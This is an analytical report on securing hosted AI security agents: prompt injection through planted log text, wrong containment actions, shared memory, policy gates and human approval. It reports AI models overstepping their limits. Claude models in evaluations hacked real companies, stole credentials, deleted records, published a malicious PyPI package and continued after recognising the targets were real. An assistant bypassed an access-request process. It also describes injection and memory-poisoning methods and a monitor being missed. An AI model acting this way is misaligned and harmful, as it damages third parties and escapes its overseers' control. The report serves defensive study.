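Text planted by an attacker can mislead an AI agent without looking like a command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sent requests that caused errors and so placed false explanations of technical faults in the logs, each with a "repair" that would weaken the system. Agents for IT operations, running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, recommended or carried out the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The researchers also tried ten ordinary planted commands against the easiest target, and none worked.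 Training a model to reject familiar attacks evidently gives little protection against plausible false explanations.

People who approve an agent's actions may also believe the attacker's lie. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details about the system to the attacker's explanation, which made it more convincing. An agent may also hide what it has done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an account of a public competition with 41 scenarios, counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action and conceals it in its final answer. In one scenario, a planted email tells the agent to mark an important message as read and leave it out of a summary. A supervisor who sees only the summary cannot catch this, so approval works best when the person also sees the original records.

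One defence stopped every attack that Pasquini and colleagues had devised. Before the agent read a log, their software substituted neutral labels for all text that an outsider could have written. This reduced the agents' performance only slightly, because such text rarely helps to explain a technical fault. The researchers expect their attack to work on security agents as well, but the defence would probably reduce those agents' performance much more, because the attacker's words are often the evidence. An agent that cannot read a phishing email or the payroll clerk's new inbox rule may be unable to judge either.

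A second model can instead check the text and let most of it through. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested such a layer in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, partly on behalf of the security vendor Clone Systems. The layer raised detection of planted instructions from 25% to 94.5% in 200 examples, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The 25% is how often the unprotected model recognised an attack when asked, so it does not mean the model would have obeyed the other 75%. The median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. A lighter version was faster but caught only 58%.

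The researchers took their examples from public collections of harmful requests and placed them in logs, sometimes disguised. Such requests are easier to recognise than a false diagnosis written for a particular system, and Pasquini and colleagues found that their own texts consistently evaded three leading detectors. The 94.5% may therefore be too optimistic when the attacker is skilled.

Commercial agents are also vulnerable to planted instructions. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, the startup Tenet hid instructions in logs and alerts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026), the attack worked nine times out of ten on a setup recommended by the internet company Cloudflare. Tenet has a commercial interest in the result because, as SecurityWeek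 notes, it sells protection against rogue agents. The test also used a coding agent rather than an AI security analyst, though both may read the same alerts.

Shah argues that least privilege and human approval work even if nobody detects the planted text. This is true for commands that the agent has no reason to issue. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests a related rule, that agents managing networks should not act when the only authorisation appears in untrusted text. But least privilege and human approval don't help much when the attacker wants the agent to do nothing, because if the agent closes the case as harmless, there is no action for a person to approve.

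### Wrong and provoked containment

Agents can also cause an outage without an attacker's help. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated intrusions each. In these, an attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to take data. The model had up to 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset users. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 33 of 40 cases, DeepSeek 3.2 in 26, Gemini 3 in 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18.

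The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. They checked trusted evidence about the machine or account before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Sonnet 4.5 waited longest, until about the eleventh step on average, and made the fewest mistakes. However, it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 intrusions, which Barnes's scoring did not penalise.

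No human analysts took the same test, so its results cannot show that agents are worse than people. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to try them. Every case also contained a real attack, whereas most alerts on a working day are false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real. An agent that contains 90% of the real intrusions and wrongly acts on only 1% of the harmless alerts would take 45 correct actions and about 100 wrong ones. Over two-thirds of its containment actions would affect innocent users.

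A short list of permitted actions reduces the possible damage, but the agent can still choose badly from it. Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose only from actions such as blocking an internet address or disabling a user, while other software checked the details and wrote the command. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model correctly proposed blocking the source of a password-guessing attack. When the alerts concerned a stolen account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account. The researchers count this as a success for their design because the model stayed within the list. A real attacker could have signed in again from another address. (People had to approve every action in the test, and nobody carried any out.)

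Some attackers may want to cause an outage, which Koutidis and colleagues include among an attacker's goals. They warn that, in a factory, a wrong action could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller. The attacker can also choose when the agent starts work. In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, more than 100 web errors within a minute triggered an alert that started the agent, and the requests that caused the errors also carried the planted text. Barnes found that planted text that fitted the scenario influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases, while obvious attempts rarely did.

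Attackers were provoking automated defences long before AI. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a user name can lock its owner out. A fixed rule lets the attacker trigger only the programmed response, while an agent with ten different powers offers more responses to trigger. The agent may also detect the trick, as the IT agents did in just over half of the tests with ordinary planted commands. Crude provocation may therefore work less well on agents than on fixed rules, although a careful story may work better.

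### Memory shared between customers

A provider's agent is more useful if it remembers earlier cases, but shared memory can carry one customer's data to another. Suppose the agent stores a note from the payroll clerk's case. A useful general note would describe an unfamiliar login followed by a rule that hides replies from a bank. If the note also names the clerk and the bank, the agent may retrieve it during a similar case for another customer and include those details in its report. A search that fails to filter by customer could expose the whole case file. Logs increase the risk because they often contain passwords and internal addresses, as Koutidis and colleagues point out.

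If the provider trains a model on customers' cases, the data become harder to remove, because deleting one customer's records from a model's weights is not as simple as deleting a note from a database.

False information can spread in the same way. An attacker might plant evidence at one customer that causes the agent to record a hostile internet address as a harmless service. The agent would then ignore that address at every customer that shares the memory, long after the original log entry is deleted. Lazer and colleagues list memory poisoning among the systemic risks of agents, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet's attack can leave a backdoor in an agent's memory.

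Human analysts also carry lessons between customers, which is one of the main reasons to hire a provider. They can be indiscreet, but they seldom remember a log line word for word, and a colleague can ask how they know something. A provider could give each customer's agent a separate memory and share only detection rules that a person has reviewed, but this would slow the sharing that makes a large provider valuable. The experiments with planted logs described above did not test memory shared between customers, so they do not show how often such leaks would happen.

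### The same error at every customer

An attacker who finds a text that works on one AI agent can use it again elsewhere, because copies of an agent share a model and usually most of their instructions. Two human analysts, by contrast, may judge the same alert differently. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five runs and obeyed a better-disguised one in all five, so its average of 53% combines texts that worked every time with texts that never did. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, describes a similar risk with shared web pages and documents, which an attacker has to poison only once to affect many agents.

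Suppose an attacker sends the same text to the AI agents of 500 customers, with a 10% chance of deceiving each one. If the agents err independently, the text will deceive about 50 of them, and nearly always between 30 and 70. If they all respond alike, it has a 90% chance of deceiving none and a 10% chance of deceiving all 500. The average is the same, but a bad outcome grows from about 70 deceived agents to 500. An attacker who can buy the service or rent the same model can also test texts in advance and send only one that works.

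Ordinary software has this weakness too, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in July 2024, so it is new mainly in comparison with a team of analysts. A provider can correct all copies of an agent at once, which is faster than retraining a large team, but someone has to notice the error first.

### Anthropic's tests on Irregular's network

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during tests of their ability to attack. These incidents were not failures of a defensive product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing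 firm that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other about the network's isolation. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that ended with unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

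Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also deleted records.

In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 stole credentials from the scanner and used them to enter more of the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application,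 and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the network was open, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package, but nobody traced it to the test at the time.

Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

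Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found models' stated reasoning unreliable. Anthropic later conceded that its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

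None of this gives an error rate for security agents, because the models had been told to attack and lacked their usual safeguards. The incidents are more informative about split responsibility. Irregular supplied the network and Anthropic wrote the prompt, but neither made sure that the description in the prompt was true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

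A hosted security agent can have the same gap, because the customer knows which server runs the hospital's pharmacy but the provider writes the agent's instructions. If those instructions describe the server as a spare, the agent may isolate it without checking first. Human contractors get wrong briefings too, but they may be more likely to question them. Anthropic thought a person who had to go to such lengths to publish the package would probably have realised the exercise had become real.

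Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the model in real time. It also wants boundaries phrased as orders, such as "do not access the internet", because a statement like "you have no internet access" becomes false if the network is open by mistake, while the order still applies. Monitoring with another AI has limits. In later tests, Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

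### Comparing agents' errors with analysts' errors

A provider could learn whether agents add risk by randomly assigning real alerts to human analysts or to an agent, giving both the same evidence and permissions. It would record each containment action, whether it was right, and how long any innocent user lost access. Wrongly dismissed intrusions are harder to count, so independent reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of closed cases without knowing who had closed them. If analysts wrongly contained 1% of harmless alerts and the agent 2%, about 2,300 alerts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

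Attacks with planted text may be too rare in ordinary data to measure, so the provider should add simulated intrusions to both groups, some with such text and some without. It should also record how many customers each error affected. A third group of alerts, handled by fixed rules, would show whether a problem comes from AI or from automation in general.

If the agent made no more errors than the analysts, and its errors were no more likely to affect many customers at once, there would be a strong case for treating it as an ordinary user. If it made fewer errors but they tended to affect many customers at once, most customers would still benefit, but insurers and governments would have to prepare for bad years to be worse. Blackpoint may already have some of the figures needed for this comparison from its trial of its agent against its analysts.

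## Limiting what the hosted agent can reach and do

Some people accept hosting on the condition that the customer limits what the agent can reach and do. Opet's demand for better integrations suggests a similar view, and many vendors say they agree. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* reports that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have automated more of their response work while keeping human oversight for critical decisions, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly stress role-based permissions. However, CrowdStrike's September service lets a customer switch off human approval for a workflow, so the strictness of the limit depends on the customer's settings.

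Limits on a hosted agent look promising because the provider's advantages come mostly from reading customers' data, while much of the danger comes from its power to act on their systems. To notice an attack campaign, a provider has to compare login records from hundreds of customers, but it does not need a permanent right to reset all their passwords.

The earlier model of correlated losses gives a rough idea of how much limits could help. In it, one provider's 1,000 customers suffered about 10 compromises a year on average, about half of them due to the small chance that an intruder would take over the provider and reach every customer. If limits kept such an intruder to a tenth of the customers, the average would fall to about 5.5. Limits may also slow the defence, but customers would be worse off on average than with unlimited access only if the everyday risk rose from 0.5% to more than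 about 0.95%. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and whether real limits achieve it depends on who controls them.

### The five-country guidance

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

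Read literally, this rules out nearly every security agent on sale, because telemetry is sensitive and suspending an account can stop someone from working. Even an agent that cannot change anything, such as Dropzone AI's, reads sensitive data.

A supporter of security agents could reply that doing nothing is also risky. CrowdStrike's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a response to a US government consultation, reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another (the "breakout time"), and that the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells fast response, but its figures suggest that an action that seems risky when there is no attack may be the safer choice once an intruder is inside.

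In their detailed advice, the agencies also assume that agents will sometimes take dangerous actions. They recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and for high-stakes actions they want several agents to agree and a person to approve. The general rule that agents should do only low-risk work therefore makes most sense as a starting point, especially as the agencies recommend beginning with such work and expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases.

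However, the agencies think evaluation methods are still too immature to validate an agent's security reliably, so a vendor would struggle to prove that its product deserves an exception. Until methods improve, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. CrowdStrike warned in its response that fixed technical requirements can quickly become obsolete and encourage companies to meet narrow criteria at the expense of real security. That objection is fair for a rule that requires a particular filter, but weaker for a rule about who holds a credential and when it expires.

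### One identity per agent, one credential per task

If all of a provider's agents share an account, the customer can't tell from the log which agent acted, and can't cut off one without cutting off the rest. The May guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and be listed on a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register.

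In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, rules out giving an agent an employee's login because the agent inherits everything that person can reach. An agent that does a job for the whole business should run under its own identity, with permissions for that job. If it does a task for one person, each request should identify both the agent and that person, and the agent should be able to do only what both are permitted to do.

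The agent's credentials can then be temporary. In the payroll clerk's case, the agent would request permission from a credential service to end one user's sessions. The service would check that an open case names the clerk, then issue a credential for that action and that user, valid for 15 minutes. If a customer has two such cases a week, working credentials exist for 26 hours a year, compared with 8,760 hours for a standing credential. A thief who copies the agent's memory at a random moment is therefore far less likely to get a working credential.

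Short-lived tokens do not help against a thief who can request new ones. The intruder in the ConnectWise case held an application credential that could obtain fresh tokens at every organisation that had given consent, so shorter token lifetimes would have achieved little. Thakker describes the same mistake on a smaller scale, where a short-lived token is stored beside a refresh token that can replace it. The credential service therefore has to be under the customer's control, or at least out of reach of an intruder at the provider.

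A customer can also make stolen tokens harder to use. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, recommends techniques that require software to prove it holds a secret key whenever it presents a token. A thief who copies the token can't use it without also copying the key.

CrowdStrike sells temporary access for customers' own agents. According to its product chief, AJ Shipley, each agent gets a unique identity, has access only for the length of a task, and never has more privileges than the person who started it (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius*, 2026, coverage of an event that CrowdStrike sponsored). That last limit works for an assistant that writes finance reports, but a security agent is usually started by an alert rather than a person, so the customer has to set a limit on its privileges explicitly.

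### Cloud roles that work for one customer

Cloud roles need a different safeguard because the provider's software uses one identity to access many customers' accounts. In the confused-deputy example from the first section, customer B registered customer A's role as its own, and the provider fetched A's data for B.

Amazon's remedy is an "external ID". The provider assigns each customer a different number, say 7731 for A and 2094 for B. A then adds a condition to its role that lets the provider in only if it presents 7731. If B registers A's role, the provider's software presents 2094 because it is working for B, and Amazon denies it access to A's account.

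The number does not have to be secret, but the provider has to assign it. If customers could choose their own, B could enter A's. A careful provider also tries each new role without the number and rejects the role if that works, because the customer forgot to require the number. Requiring it adds almost no delay and blocks no legitimate work, so there is little reason to omit it. But it protects customers only from each other. An intruder who controls the provider's software can look up every number and present the right one.

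### Separating reading, proposing and acting

Customers can also divide access among the provider's human staff by function. Microsoft lets a customer grant a partner selected administrator roles for a limited period, so the people who reset passwords don't also need the ability to change mail routing. The most dangerous rights are those that create further rights, such as assigning administrator roles or adding credentials to applications. In one tenant, the ConnectWise intruder used both of these rights to take over Huntress's permissions. A security agent can end sessions and isolate laptops without either right. The May guidance would forbid agents to change their own privileges.

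It also recommends separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader agent would go through the clerk's login records and inbox rules, where an attacker may have planted instructions, but could not change anything. It would fill in a form with an action from a fixed list, the target's name and a case number. An actuator would receive only the form and carry out the action. An attacker could still mislead the reader into requesting the wrong action, but could not use planted instructions to give the actuator a task that isn't on the list.

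Because of this separation, the actuator receives less of the evidence and is less likely to detect a mistake by the reader. A person also has to carry out any unusual response that the form doesn't include, such as removing a credential from an application.

Thakker similarly separates proposing a change from applying it. An agent can write and test a change, which should then go through the same review as a human engineer's. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* shows why proposing and applying a change should require separate permissions. It describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

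### A gate the customer controls

A policy gate is a program that checks every command before it runs. The agent has no permission to change the customer's systems. It sends its request to the gate, which has that permission and uses it only if the request passes the check.

In the payroll clerk's case, the agent sends the gate a request to end the clerk's sessions. The gate looks up the agent in the register and checks that its credential has not expired. It confirms that ending sessions is on the list of permitted actions, that the open case names this clerk, and that the clerk is not on a list of protected accounts. It counts how many people the agent has signed out in the past hour. If every check passes, the gate sends the command to Microsoft and records it in a log that the agent cannot alter. The gate accepts the request only once, so nobody can use a copy later.

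The gate should be ordinary software with fixed rules, because an attacker's text that deceived one language model might also deceive a second. It should also repeat the checks for every command. The agencies describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over one of the agent's components, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account-management functions.

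The rules have to describe what the customer wants the agent to do, since an agent may use whatever it can reach. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The actions included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade one of its maintainers to approve it. None of the agents had to escape the test environment, which worked as designed but allowed more than AISI intended.

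A gate also solves part of the problem with Microsoft's broad permissions. The permission to reset passwords covers the whole staff, but the gate can hold it for the customer and accept only requests about one person in an open case. An intruder at the provider would then have to make requests that the gate's rules allow.

The broad permission still exists, and anyone who breaks into the gate can use it. Thakker warns that such a proxy concentrates authority, and that if it approves whatever the agent asks for, it is itself a confused deputy. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current. A bank can do that, but a firm with 80 employees would probably ask its managed provider to run the gate, which would put the permission back in the provider's hands. Such a firm would benefit more from a product it could run in its own cloud account, with sensible rules already in place, than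 from another list of best practices.

### When the agent may act alone

The gate needs a rule for deciding which commands require a person's approval. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and leaving the decision to the system's designers or operators rather than to the agent.

A simple rule can decide whether the agent should act without waiting for a person. Let *p* be the chance that the intrusion is real, *M* the harm from acting against an innocent user or machine, and *W* the extra harm if a real intruder stays active during the wait. *M* depends on the action's impact and on how easily it can be undone. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *M* from acting at once and *p* × *W* from waiting, so the agent should act alone when *p* is greater than *M* / (*M* + *W*).

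The table applies the rule to three possible responses to the clerk's stolen session. The dollar figures are assumptions, and a person takes 15 minutes to answer. The agent's confidence is 31% because 45 of its 145 containment actions in the earlier example were correct.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Cost of waiting | Act alone above | Decision at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the clerk's sessions | $50 | $1,000 | 5% | Act |
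| Isolate the clerk's laptop | $300 | $3,000 | 9% | Act, if the evidence concerns the laptop |
| Shut down the payment server | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% | Ask a person |

An agent that is wrong more than two-thirds of the time can still be worth using for the first action, because a mistake only means the clerk has to sign in again. Isolating the clerk's laptop would not stop the intrusion, because the attacker is using a copied session on another machine, so it makes sense only if the laptop also shows signs of malware. The agent should consider shutting down the payment server only if the stolen account has been active on it, and even then it should not do so on its own.

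The confidence figure has to come from the agent's past results with similar cases. The model's own estimate of its confidence could be wrong, and an attacker could raise it by planting text. For the same reason, the customer should list some systems that the agent may never shut down on its own, whatever the confidence figure. The provider cannot write this list by itself because, as Shipley acknowledges, only the customer knows how critical each asset is.

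The rule also needs a cap on how many accounts the agent can sign out. Wrongly ending one session does little harm, but an agent that misreads a company-wide change of internet provider might sign out everybody. The gate could allow five accounts an hour and require a person's approval for any more. During a real attack on 50 accounts, the cap would delay the response for the other 45, so the person has to be able to lift it quickly.

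Suppose nobody can answer for six hours at night, and the intruder could do $1 million of damage to the payment systems in that time. The threshold for shutting down the server then falls from 80% to 17%, so an agent that is 31% confident should shut it down. A customer that dislikes this result can pay for someone to be on call, or prepare a smaller step in advance, such as blocking all the server's connections except the one to its card processor.

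### What limits cost, and where they stop working

Most of these controls add little delay by themselves. Human approval is the slowest, and the others mainly limit which responses are available.

| Control | Cost in speed | Cost in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Almost none | The agent stops if its registration lapses |
| Credential for one task | One extra request per task | No containment if the credential service is down |
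| Cloud role tied to one customer | Almost none | None for legitimate work |
| Rights split by function | Time to hand a case to another team | Some incidents need rights that no single team has |
| Separate reader and actuator | One extra step | Unusual responses need a person |
| Policy gate with fixed rules | Usually well under a second | Blocks correct actions that the rules did not foresee |
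| Human approval | Minutes, or hours at night | Depends on having someone awake |

The gate is fast because it uses fixed rules. A language-model filter like the one Koutidis and colleagues tested would add many seconds to each request.

A delay of minutes might give an intruder time to spread. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution, a common simple model of waiting times, with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, about 40% of intruders would reach a second machine within 15 minutes and about 7% within two. Defenders also need time to detect the intruder before they can ask for approval, so the share who spread before approval arrives would be higher. Breakout matters less for the clerk's stolen session, where the attacker may want only the mailbox.

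The customer cannot narrow the endpoint sensor's privileges very far, because the sensor needs them to work. The customer can limit which commands the agent may request, for example by allowing it to isolate a laptop but not to run scripts. These limits apply to requests the agent sends to the vendor's control plane, which then sends commands to the sensor. They therefore protect against a mistaken or deceived agent, but not against an intruder who has taken over the vendor and can send commands from the control plane directly. A customer can leave the sensor off a few critical machines, but then loses the ability to monitor them. Staged updates can also limit some of the damage.

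Read access is hard to narrow as well, because nobody knows in advance which record will matter. If the agent couldn't read the clerk's inbox rules, it would see an unfamiliar login but miss the rule that hides replies from the bank. A customer can often withhold the text of messages and files, as Attic Security's customers do. Temporary credentials help less with detection than with containment, because detection has to run all the time.

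### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks a person to approve everything can be almost as bad as one that never asks, because constant requests can teach people to click "allow". NIST compares the problem with "MFA bombing", in which attackers send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one to make them stop.

In the earlier example of a provider with 10,000 alerts a day, one analyst would need more than seven hours a day to review the agent's 145 containment actions at three minutes each. Of those actions, 100 are mistakes the analyst has to reject, and someone who approves by habit would let them all through. If the agent also had to ask before each log search, at five searches per alert, it would make 50,000 requests a day, more than people could realistically read. Approval works best when the gate handles the minor, reversible actions and people review only the few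 that could do serious harm.

US officials disagree about how much human oversight AI agents need. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* describes an October 2026 discussion in which Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection argued that people must always stay in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that, after cutbacks, agencies could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously. Rojas's approach seems more realistic for routine work, but it depends on restrictions that hold when no person is watching.

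Companies appear to be reducing human review. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at JumpCloud reports a survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US. A quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. JumpCloud sells access-management tools, and its figures cover all kinds of AI agents, not only those used for security. The figures do not show whether companies replaced review with better limits or just dropped it.

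An approval also has to come from a person. The Biometric Update article notes that if an agent can click its own "approve" button, the approval record is meaningless. For risky actions, it recommends requiring a passkey or biometric check, which the agent cannot supply, and recording exactly what the person saw.

Approval by the provider's analyst can catch an agent's error, but an intruder who controls the provider's systems may be able to forge that approval. Approval by the customer protects against both, if the customer has someone available. It might be sensible for the provider's analysts to approve ordinary containment at any hour, while the customer names two or three people who can approve shutting down a critical server. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a sequence of actions beforehand. For a stolen session, the customer could approve in advance a plan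 for the agent to end one employee's sessions, reset the password and disable new inbox rules, which would avoid three separate requests in the middle of the night.

### Who holds the emergency stop

An agent can go wrong at machine speed, so the people running it need a way to stop it. In the MeriTalk discussion, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said the employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch". When an interviewer asked Shipley in September whether CrowdStrike had one for a rogue agent, he said it did not, at least in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring.

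A customer can build part of an emergency shutoff without the provider's cooperation, which matters if an intruder controls the provider. It can disable the provider's application in Microsoft 365, delete the provider's role from its cloud account and set its own gate to refuse every request. These steps may not end access immediately, because tokens already in use may work until they expire. They also don't undo changes an intruder has already made, as in the ConnectWise case.

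The endpoint sensor is harder to stop because many sensors are designed to resist removal, so that intruders can't uninstall them. The code that permits removal often comes from the vendor's console, so a customer that no longer trusts the vendor may still need its help to remove the sensor. The customer should obtain the removal codes in advance, store them offline and test them on a few machines.

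The provider should have its own way to stop the agent, since it may be the first to see an agent make the same mistake at many customers. But a stop that lets one person turn off monitoring would also be useful to an attacker. Two levels of stop would reduce this danger. Any authorised employee could use the first, which would block the agent's actions but let it keep reading data and raising alerts. The second would also end its read access, and would require two people.

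*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, includes controls on what an agent can reach and do. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they may also apply to those that deploy them. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and controls that assume agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave the victims of such agents dangerously exposed.

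The JumpCloud executive adds that customers need a tested way to suspend an agent, so that they don't search through disconnected systems during an incident only to find that there is none. He also wants managed providers to examine their own agents as closely as they would an engineer with administrative rights. A drill could record how long the agent can still act after someone orders it to stop, and how long the remaining staff take to notice the next simulated attack.

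### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST has not yet published a finished guide that a customer could require its provider to follow. Its project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked for views on applying existing identity standards to agents. The same month, NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research, and will probably lead to voluntary guidelines.

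In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. It followed them on 27 October with ten principles for agent identity, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses. (NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", because an executive order requires federal agencies to use the term.)

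The principles support most of the controls described above. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST does not think any single control can stop a confused deputy, so it recommends combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

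NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to build examples with commercial products and publish a detailed practice guide, but *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still seeking comments, which NIST will review on a rolling basis. A customer can use the principles to question a provider, but the provider has no finished NIST guide to test its product against.

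MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main incident-response guidance and write new guidance on autonomous agents. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. If they are right, limits set before an agent starts work will do more good than an emergency stop.

### Testing whether a bounded agent is still useful

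None of the figures above directly measures how much harm these limits prevent. The AISI runs show what agents may do when they can reach too much, but not how often a gate would have stopped them. The breakout times show why delay can be harmful, without measuring how much delay a gate causes.

A customer could start with a cheap trial that runs the gate for a month without letting it block anything, while recording what it would have blocked. Analysts would then compare those records with the confirmed intrusions. If the gate would have stopped many correct actions, the customer could fix the rules before relying on them. Rare attacks may not occur during that month, so the trial should include simulated ones.

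A provider could run a stronger test by giving the same agent three sets of permissions. One version would have standing access, another would work through a gate with fixed rules, and the third would need a person's approval for every containment action. Testers would run the same simulated intrusions against each version and score the results as in the earlier comparison of hosted and self-run agents. Suppose the version with standing access contains 80% of the intrusions, and the provider wants to show that the gate lowers that rate by no more than ten percentage points. If the gate has no effect on the rate, about 200 intrusions per version would usually be enough. Showing a drop of no more than five points would take about 800 per version.

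The testers should also act as an intruder at the provider. They would take over each version of the agent for an hour and count how many customers' systems they could enter, how many accounts they could disable and how long each customer took to stop them. Without this intruder test, standing access would almost certainly look best, because the testers would measure only speed.

If the gated agent contained nearly as many intrusions as one with unlimited standing access, and the testers could reach only a few customers through it, the case for unlimited standing access would be very weak. If the gated agent regularly acted too late, customers would have to choose which actions to give standing permission and accept the risk for those alone. The answer may differ between stolen email accounts, where ending one session causes little disruption, and ransomware, where a delay of a few minutes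 can lead to the loss of a whole network.

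## Checking what happens inside the provider's systems

A customer that runs its own policy gate can see in the gate's log what the agent tried to do. Once telemetry reaches the provider, the customer sees very little of what happens to it. The provider may promise that only a few analysts can open the payroll clerk's login records, that the model company deletes each prompt after 30 days, and that nobody trains a model on the data. Customers of most hosted services have to take such promises on trust. Several techniques let a customer check parts of these promises. The most ambitious is confidential computing, which researchers broke repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

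### Who holds the keys

Encryption protects stored records from a thief who takes the disk, and moving records from someone who taps the network. But the agent has to read the records unencrypted, so the provider's software decrypts them into memory, where anyone who controls the machine can copy them. (Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but this is far too slow for running a large language model over a company's logs.)

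The customer can still control who can decrypt stored records. A provider typically encrypts each batch of records with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. To read the batch, software needs the holder of the master key to decrypt the data key, and the holder can refuse.

| Who holds the master key | Who could decrypt without the customer's consent | What revoking the key does |
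|---|---|---|
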